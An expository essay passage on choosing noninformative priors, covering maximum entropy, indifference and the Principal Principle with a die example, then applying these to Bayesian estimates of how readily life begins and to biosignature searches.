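The two men with different clocks knew only that the unknown quantity was a rate. Most people who need a prior know more than that, though not enough to determine every probability. Suppose someone throws a die many thousands of times and tells two observers only that the average number of spots was 4.5. What probability should they give each face on the next throw?

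If the observers know that a die's rolls average 4.5, equal credence in the six faces doesn't fit, because it gives an average of 3.5. Many other distributions do fit. The observers could give probability 1/2 each to 4 and 5, or 1/4 each to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Jaynes devised this problem to illustrate the maximum entropy rule, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits.

### Entropy and the shape of the answer

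The entropy of a distribution with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

H = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if one alternative is certain and greatest if all are equally probable. With natural logarithms, credence divided equally among the six faces has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.79. Credence divided equally among 3, 4, 5 and 6 has an entropy of 1.39, and credence divided equally between 4 and 5 has an entropy of 0.69.

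To find the distribution with the greatest entropy, we can follow the recipe in Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*.

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average must be 4.5.
2. Multiply each condition by an unknown constant and add both to H. Where H is greatest, the slope of the total with respect to each probability is zero, so −log *p*ᵢ − 1 + α + λ*i* = 0 for each face *i*.
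3. Solving for the probability gives *p*ᵢ = e^(λ*i*)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(λ*i*) over the six faces.
4. The average is 4.5 when λ is about 0.371.

Each face is therefore 1.45 times as probable as the one numbered just below it. From 1 to 6, the probabilities are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, and their entropy is 1.61. If the reported average were 3.5, λ would be zero and every face would have probability 1/6. Every face also has probability 1/6 if the observers know nothing about the average, because the second condition drops out. The principle of indifference is thus a special case of the rule.

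John Shore and Rodney Johnson justified this measure of spread in 1980 by deriving it from several requirements, which Ferro and colleagues restate. For example, the rule must give a single answer, relabelling the alternatives must make no difference, and the answer must be uniform when nothing is known. Another requirement, about separate systems, has two versions. The weaker one is that, given separate facts about two systems, it should not matter whether we analyse them separately or together. The stronger one is that the result must then treat the two systems as independent. The weaker version allows a family of measures, and only the stronger one singles out Shannon's entropy.

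Using one member of this family means minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities. For the die, this gives 1 a probability of 0.024 instead of 0.054, and 6 a probability of 0.310 instead of 0.347. Two observers who agreed only to choose the most spread-out distribution could therefore choose different distributions.

### What the rule can use

As we saw, Jaynes limited his rules to "testable" information, but his own examples show that people may have to interpret a statement before they can test a prior against it. The statement "the unknown is less than 6" needs no interpretation. But Laplace wrote that it was a bet of 11,000 to 1 that his estimate of Saturn's mass was not wrong by 1/100, and Jaynes says this becomes testable once we understand exactly what Laplace meant.

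The die's average also needs interpretation. It describes past throws, and an observer has to decide whether her expected number of spots on the next throw should equal it. After many thousands of throws, there is a strong case for this. But a 4 and a 5 also average 4.5, and nobody would conclude from those two throws that a 6 is more than six times as probable as a 1. The observers have to judge for themselves how many throws are enough.

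Two people with different information should get different answers. Jaynes imagines a Mr A, who knows certain averages, and a Mr B, who knows those and one more. Suppose Mr B also knows that half of the throws were sixes. The other throws must then average 3, so he assigns a probability of 0.1 to each face from 1 to 5. His distribution has an entropy of 1.50, below Mr A's 1.61. If he had instead learned that 34.7% of the throws were sixes, which Mr A already expected, his distribution would have been the same as Mr A's.

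Jaynes thought the rule most useful when its predictions fail, because the failure shows that some information is missing. Around 1900, physicists were in Mr A's position. They knew the average energy of a system, but the heat capacities they calculated from it were wrong. The missing information was that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes calls this an additional constraint, but it is also a fact about which states exist, so the physicists had been assigning probabilities to the wrong set of states.

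### Counting sequences of throws

Jaynes also defended the rule by counting the ways in which different proportions of the faces can arise. In a long series of throws with an average of 4.5, the maximum entropy proportions can arise in the most ways. In a thousand throws, they can arise in more than 10⁹⁰ times as many ways as equal numbers of 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s. Jaynes concluded that the maximum entropy proportions are overwhelmingly the most likely if the observer has included every constraint that operates.

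This argument treats every sequence of throws as equally likely before the average is known, as Carnap's method I did. That amounts to being certain that the die is fair, just as it did for a coin. Someone who reasons this way has to believe that a fair die happened to average 4.5 over thousands of throws, when most people would conclude that the die is loaded.

An observer who thinks the die may be loaded could spread her credence evenly over all possible loadings, as Bayes did for a coin, and keep those that fit the average. If a die has three faces and an average of 2.5, the loadings that fit are all mixtures of two extremes. In one, the die never lands on 2 and lands on 3 three times as often as on 1. In the other, it never lands on 1 and lands on 2 and 3 equally often. Averaging evenly over the mixtures gives the faces probabilities of 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625, while maximum entropy gives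 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The answers differ slightly because this observer is indifferent over loadings, while an observer who uses maximum entropy is indifferent over sequences, even though both know the same average.

### Learning that the die fell odd

Maximum entropy can also conflict with conditioning (updating by Bayes's rule). Suppose the known average is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a credence of 1/6. Someone then throws the die and reports an odd number. Conditioning raises the credence in 1, 3 and 5 to 1/3 each. But applying maximum entropy again, with the constraints that the result is odd *and* the average is 3.5, gives about 0.22 for 1, 0.32 for 3 and 0.47 for 5.

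A defender of the rule can reply that the second calculation misuses the average. The 3.5 is an average over thousands of throws, while the report is about this throw alone. Once we know that this throw came up odd, we should expect 3 spots, not 3.5. The second calculation would suit a die that never lands on an even face but still averages 3.5. This reply seems right, but it means that an observer must decide which of her facts still apply to a throw before using the rule on it.

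Another reply is to measure spread relative to the credences one already has. Among the distributions that fit the new information, we choose the one with the lowest relative entropy, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the old distribution. When the new information is that the die fell odd, this gives 1/3 to each odd face, as conditioning does. But the order of the information now matters. An observer who first hears that the average is 3.5 and then that the die fell odd ends with 1/3 on each odd face. If she hears "odd" first and then treats 3.5 as the average she should expect, she ends with 0.22 on 1, 0.32 on 3 and 0.47 on 5.

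In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), Seidenfeld proves that maximum entropy and Bayesian reasoning agree when the Bayesian starts from a uniform prior and the constraints fix only the probabilities of events, as learning that the die fell odd does. His other three results concern the failure to extend this agreement. In *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (2014), Neapolitan and Jiang accept that maximum entropy often works well in place of Bayes's rule, but find some of its results unacceptable.

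### Friedman and Shimony's result

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a deeper conflict. Consider an observer who is about to hear the average and will then apply the maximum entropy rule. If each face is *r* times as probable as the one below it, her credence in "3 or 4" will be

1 / (1 + *r*² + 1/*r*²)

The sum *r*² + 1/*r*² is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when *r* is 1. Her credence in "3 or 4" is therefore at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 only if the average is 3.5. For an average of 4.5, her credence is 0.28.

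By the laws of probability, her credence now must equal the average of the credences she might have after the report, weighted by how probable she finds each report. Since she knows nothing yet, the rule gives "3 or 4" a credence of 1/3. None of her possible later credences exceeds 1/3, so their average can be 1/3 only if they all equal 1/3 (apart from those that follow reports with a total probability of zero). She must therefore be certain that the die's average will be 3.5, even though she is supposed to know nothing about the die.

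Defenders have replied that "the average is 4.5" describes a state of knowledge rather than an event, so an observer has no credence in it beforehand. This may be true of a bare constraint on probabilities, but in Jaynes's problem somebody threw the die and calculated the average, and an observer could have bet on the result beforehand.

They have also distinguished between not knowing the average and knowing that it is 3.5. The rule gives each face 1/6 in both cases, although an ignorant observer should be ready to learn that the die is loaded. We could represent her ignorance by spreading her credence over possible averages, but then she may no longer give each face the same credence. If she thinks the average is equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5, she gives 0.20 each to 1 and 6, 0.16 each to 2 and 5, and 0.14 each to 3 and 4. These credences are consistent, but she has no information that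 favours any face.

### Counting the outcomes more finely

The observers have so far taken the six faces as their alternatives. Suppose one of them instead records the number on top and whether the side facing her shows more spots or fewer. The side always shows more when 1 is on top and fewer when 6 is on top. The other four numbers allow both results, so she has ten possible outcomes.

If she knows nothing else, maximum entropy gives each outcome probability 1/10. So 1 and 6 each have probability 1/10 of being on top, and the other numbers each have probability 1/5. If she knows that the top face averages 4.5, maximum entropy gives the probabilities in the last row of this table.

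| Rule, with an average of 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greatest entropy, six outcomes | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| smallest sum of squares, six outcomes | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
| greatest entropy, ten outcomes | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.198 | 0.321 | 0.260 |

The most probable face is now 5 instead of 6, although she has learned nothing about how the die is loaded. If she had recorded exactly which number was on the side facing her, there would have been 24 outcomes, four for each number on top, and the first row would have stayed the same. As in Shafer's example of life around Sirius, only uneven subdivisions change the probabilities.

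Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, report that present-day defenders of indifference accept this dependence on the list of outcomes. On this view, the answer follows from a particular list and a particular average, so observers with different lists should expect to disagree. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, interprets the rule in terms of a game and distinguishes several ways of applying the resulting distribution, which he says avoids the problem in many cases.

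### Continuous unknowns

When the unknown can take any value in a range, the obvious formula replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ *p* log *p*. But this quantity changes when we change parametrisation. Jaynes pointed out that nobody had derived it. Starting from a finite set of points and letting them become denser, he got

H = −∫ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)) d*x*

where *m*(*x*) is proportional to how densely the points lie near *x*. This version gives the same answer in every parametrisation, because *p* and *m* change together.

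But the rule doesn't determine *m*. If we know only that *x* lies between two limits, the distribution with the greatest entropy is *m* itself, rescaled so that its total is 1. So *m* is already the prior for someone who knows only the limits, and we must choose that prior before we can use the rule that was meant to supply it. Jaynes recognised this and called it the old ambiguity that had always plagued Bayesian statistics.

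The probabilities also depend on the choice of background measure *m*. For example, if we know only the average kinetic energy of a particle moving along a line, the probability that its energy is above average is 0.37 when *m* is flat over energy and 0.32 when *m* is flat over velocity. Physicists use the measure that is flat over velocity, but they justify it by the laws of motion, not by the entropy rule.

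Jaynes hoped to find *m* by invariance arguments like the one about the clocks. That works for many problems, but sometimes maximizing entropy with the resulting *m* gives no answer. Suppose we know the average of a positive quantity and take 1/*x* as the background measure *m*. The formula gives a density proportional to e^(−λ*x*)/*x*, whose integral is infinite, so no distribution has the greatest entropy.

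### Bertrand's chord again

Bertrand's question about a random chord has no agreed background measure. Shackel and Rowbottom point out that Jaynes did not use entropy when he answered it, so they apply the maximum entropy rule themselves. Each way of matching chords with something measurable, such as angles or distances, gives a distribution over the chords. Shackel and Rowbottom compare all these distributions using −∫ *p* log *p*, which they consider the best choice for a defender of the rule.

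This quantity can be infinite, so infinitely many distributions tie for the greatest entropy. The rule gives an answer only if they all assign the same probability to a long chord. But for every one that assigns a probability above 1/2, another swaps the roles of long and short chords and assigns a probability below 1/2. So the only probability they could all share is 1/2.

We can now divide the short chords into those less than half as long as the side of Bertrand's triangle and the rest. The same reasoning gives each group a probability of 1/2, so the short chords have a total probability of 1. But they must also have a probability of 1/2, because the long chords do. We get this contradiction if the tied distributions agree, and if they disagree, we are back to Bertrand's paradox.

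One could exclude the distributions with infinite entropy, but Shackel and Rowbottom see no principled reason to do so, because the rule is supposed to favour distributions with more entropy. Excluding them would not help either, because the even spreads over angles and over distances would then both count as maximal, and they give 1/3 and 1/2.

A defender could use Jaynes's formula with *m* instead. If *m* has a finite total, the entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that total, so the infinite values disappear. But the distribution with the greatest entropy is then *m* itself, and the observers still need a reason to choose one measure over another. Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, claims to resolve the paradox by first clarifying the "primary variate" to which the rule applies. Two observers who follow this procedure could still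 disagree if they chose different primary variates.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Even if entropy can't choose the list of alternatives, there may be a reason to spread credence evenly over a list once we have one. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, considers three versions of the principle. The first requires equal credence when there is no evidence, the second when the evidence treats every alternative alike, and the third whenever the evidence allows equal credence. Suppose we know only that a die has at least a 10% chance of landing on 6. This evidence singles out one face, so the second version does not apply, but the third still gives each face 1/6.

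Williamson argues for the third version by considering what a person might lose by having certain credences.

1. Fully believing a truth costs nothing.
2. The less one believes a truth, the more one should expect to lose.
3. The loss on a proposition depends only on one's credence in it.
4. Losses on independent questions add up.

The loss on a true proposition is therefore proportional to minus the logarithm of one's credence in it. Someone who gives each face 1/6 loses log 6, or about 1.79 units, whichever face comes up. Any other credences that add up to 1 give some face less than 1/6 and so risk a greater loss. Equal credences thus make the largest possible loss as small as it can be.

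The same idea supports the maximum entropy answer for the die with an average of 4.5. If we count only losses on the six faces, an observer who holds the credences in the first row of the table has an expected loss of 1.61 units, whatever the chances of the faces, as long as the average roll is 4.5. With any other credences, her expected loss would be higher if the chances matched that row. Williamson's version also counts losses on propositions that cover several faces, such as "the die landed on an odd number".

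The argument assumes a finite list of the most specific possibilities that the person can entertain or express. Williamson also requires that the rule for adding up losses treat these possibilities alike. Someone who can express only "life" and "no life" protects herself best by giving life a probability of 1/2, while someone who can also express "planets but no life" does so by giving it 1/3. Neither has made a mistake by Williamson's standard.

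The philosopher Richard Pettigrew made a similar argument in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2014), based on accuracy rather than practical losses. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between a person's credences and the truth, which is 1 for the face that lands and 0 for the others. Equal credences in the six faces have an inaccuracy of 0.83 whichever face lands. Someone who gives 6 a credence of 1/2 and every other face 1/10 has an inaccuracy of 0.30 if 6 lands, but 1.10 if another face does. A person who wants to minimize her worst possible inaccuracy should choose equal credences.

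But another observer with just as much evidence might be less cautious and accept the risk of 1.10 for a chance at 0.30. Pettigrew's argument, like Williamson's, depends on both a list of possibilities and an attitude to risk. Williamson prefers the practical version because he thinks equal credence goes well beyond the evidence, and purely epistemic considerations should at most require us to conform to the evidence. If he is right, agreement between observers partly reflects a shared wish to avoid large losses.

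### From known chances to equal credences

Another argument, which makes no assumption about risk, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle: if you know that the chance of something is 70%, your credence in it should be 0.7, unless you have other information that overrides the chance. Most Bayesians accept some version of this, including many who reject indifference. In 2017 James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson argued that anyone who accepts the Principal Principle must also accept indifference.

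Landes and colleagues explain the argument with an example about goats. A farmer knows that the next goat born in her herd, Ashley, has a 70% chance of being brown, but she knows nothing about the colour of another goat, Francis. The argument adds two conditions to Lewis's principle.

- Learning that Francis is brown should leave her credence about Ashley at 0.7.
- Learning only that Ashley and Francis are the same in this respect, both brown or both not brown, should also leave it at 0.7.

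Let *f* be her credence that Francis is brown. By the first condition, she gives 0.7*f* to both being brown and 0.3(1 − *f*) to neither being brown. After learning that they are the same, her credence that Ashley is brown becomes

0.7*f* / (0.7*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*))

This must equal 0.7 by the second condition, which is true only if *f* is 1/2. If she had started with *f* = 0.2, learning that the goats were the same would have lowered her credence about Ashley to 0.37. Landes and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because she has no evidence about Francis that could count against the known chance.

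In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew rejects the second condition. On his account, someone who has extra information should still match her credence in an event to its known chance only if every chance distribution that might be true makes the information and the event independent. Information that two things are the same fails this test. He also gives a direct counterexample, in which a person with no evidence considers whether a sample of uranium will decay within an hour. For all she knows, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, and she can satisfy Lewis's principle with a credence other than 1/2.

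Landes and colleagues reply that this account leaves Lewis's principle almost powerless. Suppose you know that a coin in Quito has a 50% chance of landing heads, and that high tide at your local beach tomorrow is at 8.51 am. For all you know, the two could be linked, so on Pettigrew's account you could reasonably give heads a credence of 0.99. They think this is unreasonable by normal standards. A critic could answer that somebody with ordinary knowledge of coins and tides has good reason to think they are unconnected, whereas the principle concerns a person with no evidence at all.

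Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, give a smaller counterexample. It has three possible worlds with credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. At each of the first two worlds, the first has a chance of 1/3 and the second has a chance of 2/3. The third world has a chance of 1 at itself. Credence matches chance throughout, but no combination of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 adds up to 1/2, so Lewis's principle alone does not require a credence of 1/2 in anything. Hawthorne and colleagues can reply that the example violates their extra conditions. The dispute is then about whether those conditions are part of what makes the principle plausible.

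The second condition also needs a restriction, because if it applied to every proposition, the farmer would have to give 1/2 both to Francis being brown and to four other goats all being brown, which leads to contradictions. Landes and colleagues therefore apply it only to "atomic" propositions, which the language does not build out of simpler ones. Suppose that a second farmer, who like the first has never seen Francis, has a single basic word, "dun", for a goat that is both brown and horned. For her, "Francis is dun" is atomic and gets a credence of 1/2. The first farmer has to express it as "Francis is brown and Francis is horned", and if she treats the two parts as independent, she gives it 1/4.

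## How readily life begins, judged from the same facts

Astrobiologists who ask how readily life begins have the same evidence and agree on most of the mathematics, yet they choose different noninformative priors. We know of only one origin of life, our own. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and rocks in Greenland contain traces of microbes from 3.7 billion years ago. Life began within about 700 million years of the first opportunity, which seems to show that it begins easily.

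But nobody could have observed a very late start to life on Earth. People capable of dating rocks appeared almost four billion years after the earliest known life, and the brightening Sun may end plant life in another 0.9 billion years. If evolution usually takes this long to produce observers, then observers find themselves only on planets where life began early, even if life rarely begins.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, built this selection effect into a simple model. Life begins at a steady average rate of λ times per billion years on a suitable planet, so the probability that it has begun after a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Let *t*₁ be the time by which life had begun on Earth, and *t*₂ the latest time at which it could have begun and still produced observers by now. The probability that life began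 by *t*₁, given that it began by *t*₂, is

(1 − e^(−λ*t*₁)) / (1 − e^(−λ*t*₂))

If the rate at which life begins, λ, is very high, the probability that life began by *t*₁, given that it began by *t*₂, is close to 1. If λ is very low, life almost certainly began only once, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere before *t*₂, so the probability is *t*₁/*t*₂. Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case sets *t*₁ to 0.2 billion years and *t*₂ to 3 billion, so the evidence favours a very high rate over a very low one by 15 to 1. In one of their conservative cases, with 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

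Once λ is well below one in ten billion years, lowering it further hardly changes the formula's result. We therefore can't use life's early start on Earth to distinguish a universe where life begins on one suitable planet in a thousand from one where it has begun only here.

### Three priors on one rate

Spiegel and Turner compared three priors, one flat over the rate λ, one over its logarithm, and one over the average wait, 1/λ. The table shows the probability each prior gives, in the optimistic case, to a rate below one per billion years.

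| Flat over | Limits | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate | 0 to 1,000 per billion years | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| logarithm of the rate | 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years | 50% | about 12% |
| average wait | 0.001 to 1,000 billion years | 99.9% | 99.4% |

A scientist with the first prior is almost certain that life begins readily, and one with the third is almost certain that it doesn't, but both were that confident before they examined any geological evidence. Spiegel and Turner prefer the second prior because it expresses ignorance even of the rate's order of magnitude. They conclude that life's early start on Earth should encourage people who hope that life is common, but that the evidence is also consistent with life being extremely rare.

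Their 12% also depends on the lower limit. They considered limits as low as 10⁻²² per billion years, which corresponds to roughly one origin of life in the observable universe. With that limit, their formula gives low rates a probability of more than a third.

### Two colleagues who worked separately

Three years earlier, Brendon Brewer had criticised the same optimistic argument in an unpublished manuscript. Spiegel and Turner learned of it only after submitting their own, so the two works come close to a real test of whether isolated observers agree.

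Brewer and Spiegel and Turner agreed on the form of the prior. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) gave the average wait a prior density proportional to 1 divided by the wait. This is equivalent to the 1/λ prior that Jaynes's two men derived from their clocks, and Brewer chose it for the same reason, that the unit of time should make no difference. Spiegel and Turner likewise wrote of "scale-invariant ignorance". Nothing known about the origin of life favours one unit of time over another, so an isolated colleague could find this reason too, although Brewer had learned it from Jaynes.

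Brewer did not agree with Spiegel and Turner on the limits for how long life takes to begin. He set no upper limit on the wait, so his posterior had an infinite total and he could not give a probability that life is rare. Spiegel and Turner could give one because they chose limits, but they admitted that nobody knows the right ones.

Both works were replies to the astronomers Lineweaver and Davis, who concluded in 2002, with 95% confidence, that the chance of life beginning on a planet like Earth exceeds 13%. Lineweaver and Davis had spread credence evenly over the chance that life begins within a set time. Brewer calls this assumption unintentional and objects that it makes a chance between 0 and 0.02 no more plausible than one between 0.49 and 0.51, which almost excludes a chance of one in a million. Yet Bayes recommended an even spread over an unknown chance for an event about which we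 know nothing, so Lineweaver and Davis used an older way of representing ignorance than their critics did.

Ignorance can also lead to a far more pessimistic prior. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) starts from uncertainty about how many conditions a planet must meet before intelligence evolves. Each extra condition multiplies the probability by a small factor, so Lacki spreads credence roughly evenly over the order of magnitude of the exponent. A probability between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gets about the same weight as one between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The prior favours our being isolated, though Lacki warns against confidence in that conclusion.

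### Kipping's reruns of Earth's history

The astronomer David Kipping wanted a prior without an arbitrary limit. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), he imagined rerunning Earth's history many times. He required the prior to be "fair", giving even odds that life begins in more than half of the reruns, and "unbiased", making the expected share of reruns with life one half. Among priors that are powers of λ, these conditions led him to 1/λ, but they did not set the lower limit, and his results changed with that limit.

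So he put the prior on the share of reruns in which life begins, *f* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*), where *T* is how long Earth stays habitable, about 5.3 billion years. Life either begins in a rerun or doesn't, just as a coin lands heads or tails, so Jeffreys's general rule gives *f* the same prior as a coin's chance of heads, proportional to 1/√(*f*(1 − *f*)). He didn't need to choose limits for this prior, because a share always lies between 0 and 1.

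Changing the prior matters most for the probability that life is very rare. Kipping's prior gives a probability of 0.06% that life would begin in fewer than one rerun in a million. A prior flat over the logarithm of the rate, from 10⁻²² to 1,000 per billion years, gives a probability of 61%.

Fairness and lack of bias do not single out Kipping's prior, because every prior that treats *f* and 1 − *f* alike has both, including the flat one. Kipping's other reason is that life probably begins either in almost every rerun or in almost none, since it would be a coincidence if the laws of nature produced it about half the time. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) presents this as Jaynes's argument about the unlabelled compound, with planets in place of beakers. But the argument supports Haldane's prior, 1/(*f*(1 − *f*)), at least as well, and for low rates that prior is the same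 as 1/λ. Kipping set it aside because it is improper and leads to an improper posterior, which is a good statistical reason but not information about life.

An independent observer could apply Jeffreys's rule, as Kipping did, and still reach a different prior, because the result depends on the experiment the observer imagines. Kipping imagined recording *whether* life begins in a rerun. Someone who instead imagines waiting until life begins and recording *when* gets a prior proportional to 1/λ. Our situation is closer to recording when life began on a planet where it must have begun within a fixed time. For that experiment, the rule gives a prior that is almost flat at low rates, so rare life gets very little weight.

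### Odds that seem to need no prior

Kipping also calculated odds that he describes as independent of the prior on the rates. He compared life starting quickly with life starting slowly, assuming in both cases that intelligent observers evolve slowly. Let *t* be the time by which life had left a trace. Life began at some unknown moment before *t*, so the time observers took to evolve is uncertain by the same amount.

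1. If life begins almost at once, the time observers take is equally likely to fall anywhere in the habitable period *T*. The chance that it falls in the interval that fits the record is *t*/*T*.
2. If life is slow too, the two waits can be any pair that adds up to less than *T*. These pairs fill a triangle of area *T*²/2, with all parts equally likely. The pairs that fit the record fill a square of area *t*², so the chance is 2*t*²/*T*².
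3. Dividing the first chance by the second gives odds of *T*/(2*t*) in favour of fast life.

In 2020, Kipping calculated minimum odds that life begins readily, since the odds are higher if observers can evolve more quickly. The minimum was 2.8 to 1 using the oldest undisputed microfossils and 8.7 to 1 using disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago. When he averaged over the rate at which intelligence evolves, the odds for the earlier date rose to 9.5 to 1 with a Jeffreys prior on the share of reruns in which intelligence evolves, and to 9.6 to 1 with a flat prior. He also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

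Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the calculation with an estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. This raised the odds in favor of rapid abiogenesis to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. The odds stay above 11 to 1 for any assumed lifespan of Earth's biosphere, although the uncertainty in the date alone allows odds between about 10 to 1 and 18 to 1. Kipping adds that further study may overturn the date and that planets like Earth may be rare.

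These odds measure how far the evidence should shift a person's credence, so the resulting probability still depends on where the person started. Odds of 13 to 1 mean a probability of 93% only for someone who began with equal credence in fast and slow life. Starting with equal credence applies the principle of indifference to two alternatives, as in Shafer's example of life around Sirius. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) explicitly assumes equal priors. It argues that we should assess the evidence as if life had not yet begun on Earth, which removes the selection effect, and it puts the probability of fast life above 0.91.

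Someone who spreads their credence evenly over the logarithm of the rate, down to 10⁻²², starts out 88% sure that the rate is below one per billion years. Odds of 13 to 1 would leave this person far less convinced. Kipping calls such odds "strong evidence", but Spiegel and Turner had already obtained 15 to 1 in their optimistic case, and they called that result borderline and the evidence "inconclusive".

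### Prior to what?

Colleagues can also disagree because they adopt the same prior at different stages. Brewer's 2008 formula treats our existence and the present date as known before the prior is assigned, so only the date of life's origin counts as new evidence. Kipping's formula also counts the present date as new evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows that the two formulas are compatible, because each is part of a longer one.

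The difference matters if both scientists choose 1/λ as their prior. Suppose life can begin at any time during the Sun's main lifetime of 10 billion years, of which 4.5 billion have passed. Counting the present date as evidence multiplies the weight of very low rates, relative to very high ones, by 0.45. With the same facts and the same formula for a prior, the two scientists would have odds that differ by a factor of more than two.

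The longer formula also includes the evidence that someone exists. With *N* habitable planets, the probability that life begins somewhere is 1 − e^(−*N*λ*T*), which becomes tiny once λ is far below 1/(*NT*). This gives the lower limit missing from both Brewer's analysis and Spiegel and Turner's, but only for people who agree on *N*. Brewer and colleagues use a million planets as an illustration and note that the true number may be much larger. They still conclude that life's early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

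### What a second origin would settle

Older fossils can't settle whether life is rare. If life began only 10 million years after Earth became habitable, the odds would be 300 to 1 in favour of a high rate of life beginning, but a prior with a low enough lower limit on that rate could still outweigh them.

Evidence of a second, independent origin would have much more effect, because observers didn't have to find themselves in a solar system where life began twice. Spiegel and Turner considered what would follow if life were found to have begun separately on Mars within half a billion years. The probability of life beginning in that time is 1 − e^(−0.5λ), which approaches zero as λ does. With the prior flat over the logarithm, the probability of a rate below one per billion years falls to about 1% in the optimistic case, and the lower limit no longer matters. With the prior flat over the average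 wait, it falls from 99.4% to a little under half. An observer with the first prior would then be nearly certain that the rate is above one per billion years, while an observer with the second would be undecided until someone found another case.

A single discovery farther away would also be strong evidence that life is common. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) uses a prior flat over the logarithm of the number of planets in the Galaxy with detectable signs of life. With this prior, one detection within 100 light years, in a survey that covered every such planet in that range, would give a probability above 95% that the Galaxy has more than 100,000 of them.

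Finding no life would bring observers to a weaker kind of agreement. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, tried five priors on the share of planets with life, including the flat prior, Jeffreys's and an extremely pessimistic one. They report that 20 to 50 certain non-detections make the conclusions fairly independent of the prior. All five priors then lead to a small share, but the estimates still differ. After 40 non-detections, the average estimate is about 1 in 42 with the flat prior and about 1 in 8,000 with the pessimistic one. In a galaxy with billions of planets, that is a difference of many millions of planets with life. If astronomers assume that 20% of their non-detections are wrong, their estimate of the share can't fall below 20%, however many planets they observe.

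### Signals that something else might produce

So far, we have assumed that every apparent sign of life comes from life. But chemistry alone can produce oxygen in a planet's atmosphere, and there may be other lifeless sources of such signals that nobody has thought of. In *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, Kipping (2026) calls these sources confounders. If *f* is the share of planets where life produces a signal and *c* is the chance that a confounder does, a planet shows the signal with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*).

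Kipping argues that we know as little about *c* as about *f*, and gives both the same noninformative prior. He then compares the hypotheses that *f* is zero and that *f* is above zero, and asks how many planets a perfect instrument must observe before the odds reach 10 to 1.

| Prior on both *f* and *c* | Planets needed to favour no life, if none shows the signal | Planets needed to favour life, if all show it | Odds for no life after 25 planets without the signal |
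|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 9 | 12,366 | 26 to 1 |
| Jeffreys's | 32 | 44 trillion | 8.9 to 1 |
| "uniform-outcomes" | 99 | 67 trillion | 5.1 to 1 |

The last column matches the planned size of a survey by NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory. If three astronomers with different priors found no signal on the same 25 planets, only the one with flat priors would have strong evidence against life. If all 25 planets showed the signal, none of the three would have strong evidence for life. With flat priors, the odds in favour of life after *N* signals from *N* planets are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1). This sum grows very slowly because a common confounder explains the signals as well as common life does.

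Kipping considers the uniform-outcomes prior the most defensible. When 25 planets are observed, it makes every number of signals from 0 to 25 equally probable. He looked for such a prior because flat priors on *f* and *c* make signals more likely than not before anyone looks, and give only a 0.15% chance that none of the 25 planets will show one. The density of the uniform-outcomes prior is proportional to 1/√(−log(1 − *x*)), where *x* stands for *f* or *c*.

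This is the reasoning Bayes used about the number of heads, so an isolated colleague might well think of it. But Kipping has two unknowns where Bayes had one. Making every number of signals equally probable determines the prior for the total chance of a signal, but not how to divide that chance between life and confounders. Kipping treats the two alike. One could instead give life a larger or smaller part, measured by a number *a* between 0 and 1, and still make every number of signals equally probable. The odds for no life after *N* planets without the signal are then (*N* + 1)^*a*. Kipping's choice of *a* = 1/2 gives 5.1 to 1 for 25 planets, while 1/4 gives 2.3 to 1 and 3/4 gives 11.5 to 1. To agree on Kipping's prior, colleagues who share Bayes's idea must therefore also be indifferent between life and unknown chemistry.

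Putting a ceiling on *c* helps, but the number of planets needed depends heavily on the ceiling. With flat priors, 14 planets that all show the signal are enough if *c* can't exceed 0.9. A ceiling of 0.99 requires 83, and one of 0.999 requires 461. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify one ceiling over another.

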